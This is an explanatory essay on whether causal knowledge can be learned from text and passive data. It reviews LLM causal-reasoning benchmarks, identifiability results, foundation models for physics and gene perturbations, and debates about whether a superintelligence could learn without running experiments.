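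Their more practical complaints are that models' causal judgements change with the wording, and that some studies got good results by putting the right answer in the prompt. They recommend using language models only to speed up the search for a diagram, and using statistical tests on the data to determine whether an arrow exists and which way it points. But those tests often can't distinguish between Markov equivalent diagrams, which is where a fact from a book would help most.

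### What the words leave out

A theorem from August 2026 limits what anyone can learn from words alone. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, consider a speaker who intends a meaning M in a context C and produces an utterance U. They split the listener's uncertainty, measured in bits, into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

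The first part of the uncertainty remains even if the listener knows the context, while the context would resolve the second. If a builder shouts "Slab!", and this is equally likely to mean "bring me a slab" or "look out", the word leaves one bit of uncertainty. A colleague who can see the site knows which is meant, but someone who has only the word will be right half the time at best, however much text they have studied.

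Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. The task was to identify the pronoun each speaker meant, including in the fifth of lines where the speaker had dropped it. According to the theorem, accuracy could not exceed about 93%. Copying the pronoun when it was present and guessing "I" when it was missing gave 85% accuracy, and language models did little better. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

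The theorem is about a speaker's intended meaning, not causes, and its "context" includes everything outside the current utterance, even the previous line of dialogue. A model that reads the whole script therefore has much of the context that was missing from the test. If all the text ever written were treated as a single utterance, the theorem would limit what a reader can recover about anything that nobody wrote down, but it wouldn't determine how much that is.

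For causal questions, the missing context is often how people came to be treated. "Patients who took the drug did better" could describe a trial or the misleading hospital records. If the author didn't mention who chose the treatment, and no other document records it, a reader can't tell from the sentence.

### Recalling causes and working them out

Language models are good at recalling well-known causes. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that GPT-4 could tell cause from effect in about 97% of the Tübingen pairs, given only the variables' names. Methods that use the measurements get around 70% to 75%. But people had long written about pairs such as altitude and temperature, and the answers to the test were public. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models such as GPT-3.5 and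 Claude 3 Opus fell steadily as the texts behind the questions got newer, which suggests that they relied heavily on recall.

A test called Corr2Cause removes the names, lists which variables correlate and which are independent given others, and has the model judge whether a causal claim must be true. For the coin data, the claim "X directly causes Y" fails, because it holds in the chain but not in the fork. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports F1 scores, which fall if a model accepts false claims or misses true ones. Random guessing scored 20 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 29. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 66 when the prompt described the PC algorithm, and 84 when separate prompts took it through the algorithm's stages. These models are also old, but the difference between their scores shows how quickly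 results from 2023 went out of date.

Each item in CLadder, another test from 2023, contains a causal diagram described in words, some probabilities and a yes-or-no question about seeing, doing or counterfactuals. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the same software.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5, answering at once | 81.4% |
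| Simple classifier using surface features | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 94.7% |

The classifier, which does no causal reasoning, used features such as the question's length, certain phrases and the first two probabilities. In questions about average effects, these probabilities are usually the outcome rates with and without the treatment, and knowing which is larger is nearly always enough to answer correctly. The same comparison made the harmful drug look good, so confusing correlation with effect seldom lowers a score on the test.

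Clarke and colleagues then deleted the diagram and background from each question. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points across five leading models. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, scores stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. They conclude that the models have probably learned CLadder's quirks from published copies, though nobody outside the companies can check this. The deletions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a careful reasoner without the diagram would also compare the two rates and would usually be right.

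On CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals, commercial models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing, while the classifier scored 79%. The prompt asked for one-word answers, which may partly explain why all the commercial models did so poorly. Four open models also scored about 50% at first, but they scored 59% to 72% after Clarke and colleagues trained them on CLadder questions.

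Fresh problems are a better test of the parrot conjecture. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a new structural causal model for each problem, along with a story about it and a table of data. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and an unmeasured soil property affects both irrigation and erosion. The model being tested can write and run code but has no internet access. If the data and the story don't identify an effect, the correct response is to decline to estimate it.

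On the tasks marked right or wrong, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%, and GPT-5.5 81.0%. There were only about 34 such tasks, each attempted three times, so small gaps mean little. On numerical answers, GLM 5.3 had a slightly smaller typical error than GPT-6 Astra.

No training text contained the answers to these problems, so it is hard to maintain the narrow version of the conjecture, that models can only repeat particular facts. Even if the models learned the rules of causal inference from textbooks, applying a rule correctly to a new case is what people usually mean by reasoning. The more important limit is that each story describes its own causal structure, so the scores show that a model can work out what follows from stated causes but not that it can discover unstated ones. They also don't show what a model can learn from text alone, because companies train their models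 on feedback too.

Open-ended questions remain harder. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on the long-run consequences of imagined changes to the world. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. The models did better on scientific and technical questions than on others. Nobody can observe the true answers to these questions, so the scores also depend on what the test counts as a good answer.

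### Estimating effects from free text

Text can also be raw data about individual cases. In *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data* (2024), Nikita Dhawan and colleagues used language models to extract treatments, outcomes and background facts from sources such as Reddit posts, then adjusted for the background facts with standard methods. Their estimates were within three percentage points of the results of corresponding randomised trials.

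That is impressive for such messy data, but they tested only a few trials. People who post about a drug may also differ from those who don't. If both a bad reaction and an interest in health make people more likely to post, posting is a collider, just as hospital admission could be in the smoking studies.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Unstructured Text into Causal Inference*, studied an Amazon anti-counterfeiting programme, using about 280,000 enrolled products and 150,000 similar ones outside it. They estimated its effect on the complaint rate twice, adjusting once for more than 150 recorded features, such as sales and returns, and once for the products' written descriptions. The estimated fall was 0.94 percentage points with the recorded features and 1.1 with the descriptions. The two methods' estimates also agreed closely for groups of products (a correlation of 0.92),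 but less closely for single products (0.60).

There was no trial to compare with, so this agreement shows only that descriptions can largely replace the recorded features. If the company enrolled products for reasons that neither the descriptions nor the features capture, both estimates could be wrong by a similar amount. This is a realistic worry, because at Facebook even adjusting for 5,000 facts about each user didn't remove the bias.

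### Forecasting experiments

A model that has learned causal knowledge from text should be able to predict the results of experiments that its training text didn't describe, but it is hard to make sure that an experiment wasn't in that text. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) mentions EconCausal, a test of whether models can tell if treatments in economics and finance raised or lowered an outcome. If the studies were published before the model's training ended, a correct answer may only repeat the published result.

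In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects, and asked GPT-4 how people would respond under each condition. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization of the published results can't explain the accuracy.

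This is some of the best evidence that text contains usable causal knowledge beyond the facts it states. But a correlation doesn't show that the predicted effect sizes are right, since doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. Survey experiments are also a favourable case, because they mostly measure how people respond to words, and the training text is full of examples of that. It would contain much less that helps predict how a new molecule affects the liver.

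### What nobody wrote down

The written record of experiments is a biased sample, because researchers and journals prefer positive results. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with the published versions. The agency judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive, but 94% of the published trials looked positive. Researchers had left 22 of the less favourable trials unpublished and written up another 11 as if they had succeeded.

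Someone who read only the journals would overrate these drugs, and reading more journals wouldn't help. A reader with the agency's files could correct the mistake, as Turner and colleagues did. A reader without those files might still notice that small trials with poor results were suspiciously rare. But small trials may also get better results for real reasons, such as enrolling sicker patients who have more to gain, so correcting for the gap means assuming that poor results went unpublished. If a team abandoned a study and threw away its notes, there may be no record of it.

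Practical skill is also missing from text. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that tried to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s, and found none that had succeeded using published papers alone. The successful laboratories had been in contact with people who had already built the laser. The papers left out details that mattered, sometimes because the authors didn't realise their importance. Each of these details was a cause missing from the written account, so a reader could follow the instructions exactly and fail without knowing why.

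The largest gap in what text can teach about causes is the experiments nobody has run. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that a system can learn how to experiment from recorded experiments, but it still has to run the new ones. With 20 common medicines, there are 190 possible pairs and 15,504 possible groups of five. Doctors have tested each medicine alone and some of the pairs, but hardly any of the larger groups. A reader could predict what five of them do together by adding up their separate effects, or by knowing how each one acts in the body. If two of them interact in a way no one has noticed, both predictions could be wrong, and nothing in the existing text would show it.

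## Does accurate prediction show that a system has learned the mechanism?

A system that had learned how each medicine acts in the body might be able to work out what five of them do together. But accurately predicting existing data is weak evidence that a system has learned this, because different internal models can make the same predictions, as the coin example showed for the arrows between X, Y and Z. With photographs or raw sensor readings, the system must first work out what the variables are, because nobody has specified them.

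### Which variables lie behind the pixels?

Suppose two independent factors determine every photograph in a collection. U is the brightness of a lamp and V is the size of a ball, each measured as a departure from its average, and each follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. Now define

A = (U + V)/√2

B = (U − V)/√2.

A and B also follow independent bell curves with a variance of 1, and together they determine U and V. A model built on A and B can therefore produce the same photographs with the same frequencies. But turning up the lamp changes both A and B, and changing A alone would alter both the lamp and the ball.

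The example also extends to distributions other than bell curves. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that any two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution have infinitely many such rivals, in which every new factor depends on every old one. If U and V were uniform, for instance, one could transform each into a bell curve, mix them as above, and transform the results back into uniform variables.

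Independent component analysis, an older field, tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. If the mixtures are weighted sums, this is possible when the sources are non-Gaussian. LiNGAM relies on non-Gaussian noise in a similar way. If the mixtures can be nonlinear, there are infinitely many solutions with no simple relation to each other. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) credits this 1999 result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen.

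Real images might still have structure that a learning method could exploit. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. Settings and random starting values seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

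Data from a second environment can show which pair of factors is the true one. Suppose the lamps vary more in another set of photographs, so that U has a variance of 4. U and V are still independent, but A and B now have a correlation of 0.6. An analyst who assumed that the true factors are independent in both sets could reject A and B. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved a version of this for curved mixtures. Their method pairs each observation with extra information, such as the time, and trains a network to tell real pairings from shuffled ones. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the extra information can also be an experimental condition. It has to change the factors' distributions enough, and even then the order and scale of the factors remain unknown.

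An intervention helps more directly. If someone photographs the same scene before and after turning up only the lamp, both A and B change, so neither is the thing the lamp controls.

Recovering the factors doesn't reveal how they affect each other. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) treats learning those effects as a separate step. Markov equivalence again limits what can be learned from passive data at this step.

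### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a good test because physicists already know the mechanism. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting stars. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict each next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

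They then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces. Its predictions for the rest were poor, though the task should have been easy if the network already represented the distance and direction of the Sun. In a larger test, they searched for the formula that best described the network's forces and found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a simpler method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

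Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in the first test, which removes the planet's mass from the problem, and supplied two true forces from each test system in the second. These steps address the objection that a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so no amount of orbital data could reveal the full force on it. The researchers also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions depend on both masses, and again got a nonsensical formula.

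Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a system can predict accurately without learning the mechanism. Vafa and colleagues took networks that predicted legal moves well and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. A network can predict the next legal move without distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves, so training on that task does little to make it learn the difference.

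### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers for a bin accounted for only about 86% of the variation in its true position. A network can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance if it lacks an accurate map of space.

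Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. The table gives R², the share of the variation in each quantity that a weighted sum of the network's internal activity explains.

| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
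| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse to the past and continue it, as Kepler would have done. With two, it has too little of the curve to fit. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The only missing quantity is the acceleration, which the network can calculate from the planet's distance and direction from the star.

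Both networks learned from the same kind of orbits, so it was the limit on one network's memory that made it Newtonian. Liu and colleagues chose that limit because they already knew Newton's answer. Choosing by accuracy would have favored a longer context, which gave smaller errors. Two positions were also enough only because every simulated star had the same mass. If the masses had varied, as they did in the earlier study, the same two positions would have been consistent with either a light star or a heavy one, and the accelerations would have differed.

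Both descriptions of the orbits are correct, since Newton's laws imply the ellipses, but their predictions can differ when conditions change. If a second star passed by, continuing the old ellipse would give the wrong answer, while someone calculating forces could add the new star's pull. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would make better predictions in such cases. Their measurements show that the network contains information about the force, but not that it would predict the effect of a second star correctly.

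### What happens when a gene changes?

Biologists have measured the activity of thousands of genes in each of many millions of single cells. Several foundation models (large models trained on broad data for later adaptation) learned from these measurements. Two of the best known, Geneformer and scGPT, were trained on cells that nobody had perturbed, according to *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*. If such training taught them how genes affect one another, they should predict well what happens when someone turns a gene up or down.

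*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with very simple rules. One dataset recorded the effects of turning up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. Every model had a substantially larger error than a rule that adds up the two single effects. The adding rule cannot predict interactions, where a pair's effect differs from the sum of its single effects, but the models were no better at finding these than a rule that always predicts no change.

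For single genes that were not perturbed in the training data, no deep-learning model consistently beat a rule that predicts the average response to the other perturbations.

The same study compared passive and experimental data as sources of knowledge about genes. A simple linear model improved only slightly when it used what the foundation models had learned from unperturbed cells, but it consistently did better than every other method when it used the results of perturbations in a different type of cell. This is fairly direct evidence that, for this task, a modest amount of experimental data was more useful than a huge amount of passive data. But the evidence comes from only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

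Other groups found similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple method that beat the leading deep-learning models, and *Systema* found that predicting the average response did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on unfamiliar cells, genes and drugs. Complex models did not consistently beat simple linear ones, although here the models had trained on perturbed cells too.

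Researchers now disagree mainly about how to score the predictions. On cells from new donors, all nine methods in *VCBench* predicted changes that correlated above 0.9 with the real ones, but their lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the true lists by only about 35%. On new drugs, two methods got the direction of change right for about 81% of the affected genes, but their predicted changes averaged less than 30% of the true size. A simple additive method got the overall size about right but the direction right only 49% of the time. The best method depends on whether someone wants to know which genes respond, in which direction, or by how much.

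In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, Chen, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) also found that model rankings depended on the measure. Models that represent genes using written descriptions were competitive on some perturbation measures, perhaps because those descriptions include results from earlier experiments. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says the "jury is still out" because some newer measures favour foundation models.

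Perhaps real cell data are too noisy or too scarce. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, avoided both problems by simulating cells with 128 genes and a network of effects that they specified. They trained a model on 8 million unperturbed cells, then on 5 million more and 1 million perturbed ones. The model captured the main direction of the strongest responses, but its average error over all genes was 0.855, higher than the 0.606 from always predicting the average response.

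They also traced which inputs the model's predictions relied on. One of these traces picked out direct effects slightly better than chance when they checked it against the full network. A biologist would usually have only a short list of known links. When they checked the traces against such a list, the traces pointed to strongly affected genes but did not separate the direct targets from the rest. This was one model in one simulation, but it had far more data than most laboratories could collect.

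### Fitness or family history?

Protein models have a better record. They learn from protein sequences from many species and often predict which mutations will damage a protein. The reasoning is that natural selection removes sequences that work badly, so those that remain common should work.

Shared ancestry can also make a sequence common. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 species have the same amino acid at one position in a protein. It may work better than the alternatives, or several alternatives may work equally well and the 900 species may have inherited this one from a common ancestor. Sequencing another 9,000 related species would add more examples of the same amino acid without showing which explanation is right.

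In *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* (2022), Weinstein and colleagues proved that protein sequences alone do not identify fitness, meaning how well a protein serves the organism. They also found evidence in real data that a model which matched the distribution of sequences perfectly would estimate fitness poorly. Existing models estimated fitness well because they were too simple to fully reproduce the protein family's evolutionary history, so improving a model's prediction of the data here can worsen its account of the mechanism.

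Sequences can still contain a lot of information about mechanisms. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite work that found that models trained only on sequences contain information about which parts of a folded protein touch. Parts that touch tend to change together over evolution, because a mutation in one can make a matching mutation in the other useful. Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, add that a protein's sequence almost completely determines its shape, whereas gene activity leaves out much of what determines a cell's state. This may partly explain why models trained on cells have done worse.

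### What a competent agent must contain

Another argument considers what a system can do instead of what it can predict. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent's choices reveal how its actions affect the world if the agent succeeds often enough at many goals. Each goal has up to n steps, and for every goal the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The proof also assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see all of them, and that the rules never change.

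Their proof works by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 30% of the time. Its goal is either to press a red button and then have at most k of 100 pushes succeed, or to press a blue button and then have more than k succeed. A competent robot presses blue when k is well below 30 and red when k is well above it. By varying k and watching where the robot switches, an observer can work out that the door opens about 30% of the time. In general, if an action has an effect with probability p, the error in the estimate is at most

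√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.3, goals of 201 steps and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.05.

The result does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, whose choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state of the world.

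An agent can be competent at many goals without a full causal model. In a world with two variables, X and Y, it can plan perfectly well using the probability of each pair of values after each action. Richens and colleagues point out that these probabilities almost always fit both X → Y and Y → X. But Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under a large enough range of changes to the world's mechanisms must have learned an approximate causal model, and that the model is exact if the agent is optimal.

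These theorems show what a competent agent must have learned, but not how it can learn it. For example, an agent can reliably choose between giving everyone the harmful drug and giving it to no one only if it has learned that the drug lowers survival on average, and it cannot learn this from the hospital records alone. Richens and colleagues list confounding among the obstacles to learning an accurate model. Where an agent cannot get such a model, they say, it will have to do some of its learning by interacting with the world.

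Their own experiment avoided the problem because the training data came from actions chosen at random, which served the same purpose as the coin flip in a drug trial. They trained agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, and recovered more accurate models from the agents that could handle longer goals. According to Kori and Russo, predictions of what follows an action are predictions about interventions if the actions were random, or if nothing unmeasured affected both the action and its result. A learner could therefore use a log of someone else's random actions. To use a log of what the hospital's doctors prescribed, it would have to know how they chose and be able to adjust for it.

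## Could a superintelligence learn the world without running experiments?

If a superintelligence didn't know how the hospital's doctors chose their patients, it might find out from an old memo that nobody had connected with the records, or it might have to run a trial. People disagree about how often thinking would be enough, but even the best-known optimists accept that some experiments would be necessary.

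### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of superintelligence, makes the boldest claim. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), he writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame, "perhaps not [as] the dominant hypothesis", but as one it was considering alongside Newton's theory. His reasons are that the laws of physics are fairly simple and that people extract far less from their data than an ideal reasoner could.

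In the story, humanity receives a grid of about four million bits from flickering stars. After years of work, scientists have two leading theories. One describes objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other describes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to reject the automaton. So even in the story, scientists needed new data to decide between the two theories, despite years of thought.

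A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that a few frames leave far too much undetermined. They might reveal solid objects, three dimensions and steady acceleration, but nothing in them shows that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. If nothing else acted on two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, their mutual gravity would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes them with billions of times more force than that attraction.

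The frames can't show how gravity changes with distance either. During a two-metre fall, the Earth's pull grows by about 6 parts in 10 million if it follows an inverse-square law, and by about 9 parts if it follows an inverse-cube law. No webcam could detect the difference. The frames could also look the same if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force, if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, or if the apple were an animation. titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass came from graphics software that contained no law of gravitation.

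The best defence of Yudkowsky is that he may have meant only that the system would think of the theory, a possibility titotal acknowledges. The spaceship example helps his case, because Einstein started from the idea that people in a closed, accelerating room would feel as if they were under gravity. But on this reading the apple hardly matters, because a mathematician could write down Einstein's equations without any data. How seriously to take them would then depend on a preference for simple theories.

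Yudkowsky also points out that a reasoner learns nothing about a quantity from a bit of data if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds the reasoner considers possible. For this reason, passive records of the three coins can't show whether a chain or a fork produced them.

A real superintelligence would have much more than three frames, as titotal also concedes. It would have Cavendish's measurements and centuries of observations of Mercury. The practical question is how much more it could learn from that record than people have.

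### Thinking in place of testing

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for experimental results, in a section of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* titled *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes rather than 18, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

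But they argue that better thinking can also reduce the time spent on experiments. A smarter researcher might notice that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run several experiments at once and separate their effects afterwards. It might also build something that works whichever theory is true. Engineers, they say, gave GPS satellites one clock that allowed for relativity and one that didn't. Hedging like this isn't always possible, since a patient can't both take a drug and avoid it.

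Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as their main example. Photographs of a solar eclipse in 1919 confirmed that the Sun bends starlight as general relativity predicts. They argue that the theory was clearly right before then, because it explained the drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. Scientists often discount a theory's success with old data, since people can adjust a theory until it fits. A reasoner that could reliably avoid fitting its theories this way would need less new data.

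Einstein's work gives this some support. In 1911 he calculated only half the correct bending of starlight, and by 1915 he had corrected the figure without any new measurement of it. But he had unusually good data to work from, including precise laboratory tests showing that different materials fall at the same rate. Planetary motions also have two advantages that hospital records rarely share: few forces other than gravity noticeably disturb them, and a theory has to match them very precisely.

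### Laws of physics and facts about cells

General laws are the same everywhere, so a measurement made anywhere can help establish them. How a cell works also depends on billions of years of evolutionary accidents, and the laws of physics would allow many other kinds of cell. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so there are about 400 million ordered pairs in which one gene might affect another. No short law specifies which genes affect which others. With enough computing power, someone could in principle simulate a cell atom by atom, but they would first have to know how its atoms are arranged.

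The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the scientific literature. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulations can run faster, but researchers have to check them against real organisms, whose biology runs at its own pace. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

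Einstein's work on Mercury shows that "nothing new" is too strong. Kelly also criticised a forecast that a superhuman AI would solve protein folding for artificial proteins within hours. In 2021 the AI company DeepMind released predicted shapes for nearly every human protein, most of which nobody had fully measured. But AlphaFold, the system that made the predictions, had learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring.

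A 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI, explains why cancer is a harder problem for AI than predicting protein structures, as AlphaFold does. AlphaFold had a large, clean database, and researchers already knew how to check its answers. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and much of the relevant biology has never been recorded. "That which has not been measured cannot become training data," the article says. A biopsy shows a tumour's cells at a single moment, and measuring a cell's contents kills it, so researchers can't follow the same cell as it becomes resistant to a drug. Many older measurements are in paper notebooks or on floppy disks, and important variables probably went unrecorded.

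The article also gives the optimists' reply that a superintelligence would design better experiments and find patterns in forgotten datasets. This could save a lot of time even if trials stayed slow. Suppose one in ten drugs succeeds, each trial takes five years, and a company tests one drug at a time. Finding a drug that works would take 50 years on average. If better reasoning raised the success rate to one in two, the average would fall to ten years. It couldn't fall below five years unless an earlier sign, such as a blood marker, reliably predicted survival, and researchers would need survival data to establish that.

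### Who supplies the missing assumptions?

Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI built on today's machine learning will interpret even existing data better than people do. In their view, much of intelligence consists of judging which possibilities are realistic, and they see no sign that such systems will outperform people at this. A reasoner can fail by ruling out too much on weak grounds, or by ignoring credible information and ruling out too little.

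Dominitz and Manski's evidence is how machine learning researchers handle missing data. Most published methods fill the gaps with invented values, usually on the assumption that the data are missing at random. Dominitz and Manski found none that used weaker assumptions and reported a range. They also worry that people will trust such methods because the datasets are huge.

This is good evidence about common software but weaker evidence about what a general AI system can do. A language model can read about how a hospital prescribed a drug and suggest assumptions, as a human expert would. The best model did very well on the tests by Leban and colleagues, but each problem included a description of its causal structure, which real records often lack.

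Dominitz and Manski limit their verdict to the current path of AI. They accept that AI might someday find a better approach to uncertainty that no human can now imagine, just as people in the 19th century could not yet have understood relativity or quantum mechanics. This is a reasonable concession about choosing between decision rules such as maximin and minimax regret, where no agreed answer exists. There is less reason to expect AI to find a way around non-identification, which is a mathematical result about what data and assumptions imply.

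Recent progress in mathematics doesn't change this. AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, but a proof needs only logic and axioms that are already available. A better mathematician might discover that an effect is identifiable after all, or narrow the range of possible values for one that isn't. But with only the hospital's records, no proof could show which model of the harmful drug is true.

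Some researchers think that as AI systems grow, their internal representations converge on the same picture of reality. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) objects that even a perfect picture of the observations would not show what an intervention would do. That is true of purely observational data, but existing text also describes many interventions.

### A mystery that old data solved

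Sometimes the existing data already contains the answer. A widely used American standard for digital signatures relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seeds", 20-byte numbers that determine the curves, without explaining their origin, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. According to the best available account, an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had produced them from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

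In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that its model Claude had found the true source of the NIST elliptic curve seeds. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which the NSA had started from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing his own version of the program.

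Existing data were enough because the rival explanations predicted different seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even a million candidate seeds per second would give only about 6 × 10¹³ candidates, out of about 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte numbers. A wrong recipe would therefore have less than a one in 10³⁴ chance of producing a given published seed. Anyone with a computer can also test a guess by rerunning the generator, but no such program exists for a patient's response to a drug.

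The seeds also showed that the written record was wrong, since a reader who trusted the story about Solinas would have kept searching through jokes. But according to Valsorda, the known rules produce about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and neither he nor the others who looked into it found a good explanation for why the rest weren't published. If someone chose among them for a reason that left no trace in the numbers, more computing won't reveal it.

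### How few experiments would do?

When existing data can't decide between two explanations, a small experiment often can. In the coin example, passive records provide zero bits of information about whether the chain or the fork is true. If an experimenter sets X to 1, however, Z is 1 with probability 0.82 in the chain and 0.5 in the fork. If the chain is true, each trial provides on average

0.82 × log₂(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 × log₂(0.18/0.5) ≈ 0.32 bits.

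Each bit doubles the odds. Twenty trials provide 6.4 bits on average, which turns even odds into about 84 to 1 in favour of the chain. Y is a more accurate copy of X than Z is, so recording Y as well raises the average to 0.53 bits per trial, and 12 trials then provide about as much information as 20 did without it. A superintelligence couldn't get more than this from the same trials, but it might be better at choosing what to set and what to record.

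Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments would reveal a whole causal diagram. With N variables, N − 1 experiments are enough if each one randomises a single variable. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough. In the worst case, both numbers are also the minimum required.

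| Variables | One randomised at a time | Any number at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 19,999 | 15 |

For eight variables, one of the four "experiments" is passive observation. The other three are based on numbering the variables from 0 to 7 in three-digit binary. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the other two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other alone. This shows whether the randomised variable directly affects the other. If it doesn't, the passive data show whether the other directly affects it.

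These numbers are so small partly because Eberhardt and colleagues make favorable assumptions. They assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the study. They also assume that each experiment has enough cases to reveal every independence perfectly, and that these independences match the diagram. With hidden common causes, they conjecture that N experiments on single variables would be enough, or 2 log₂(N) experiments on many variables at once (about 29 for 20,000 variables).

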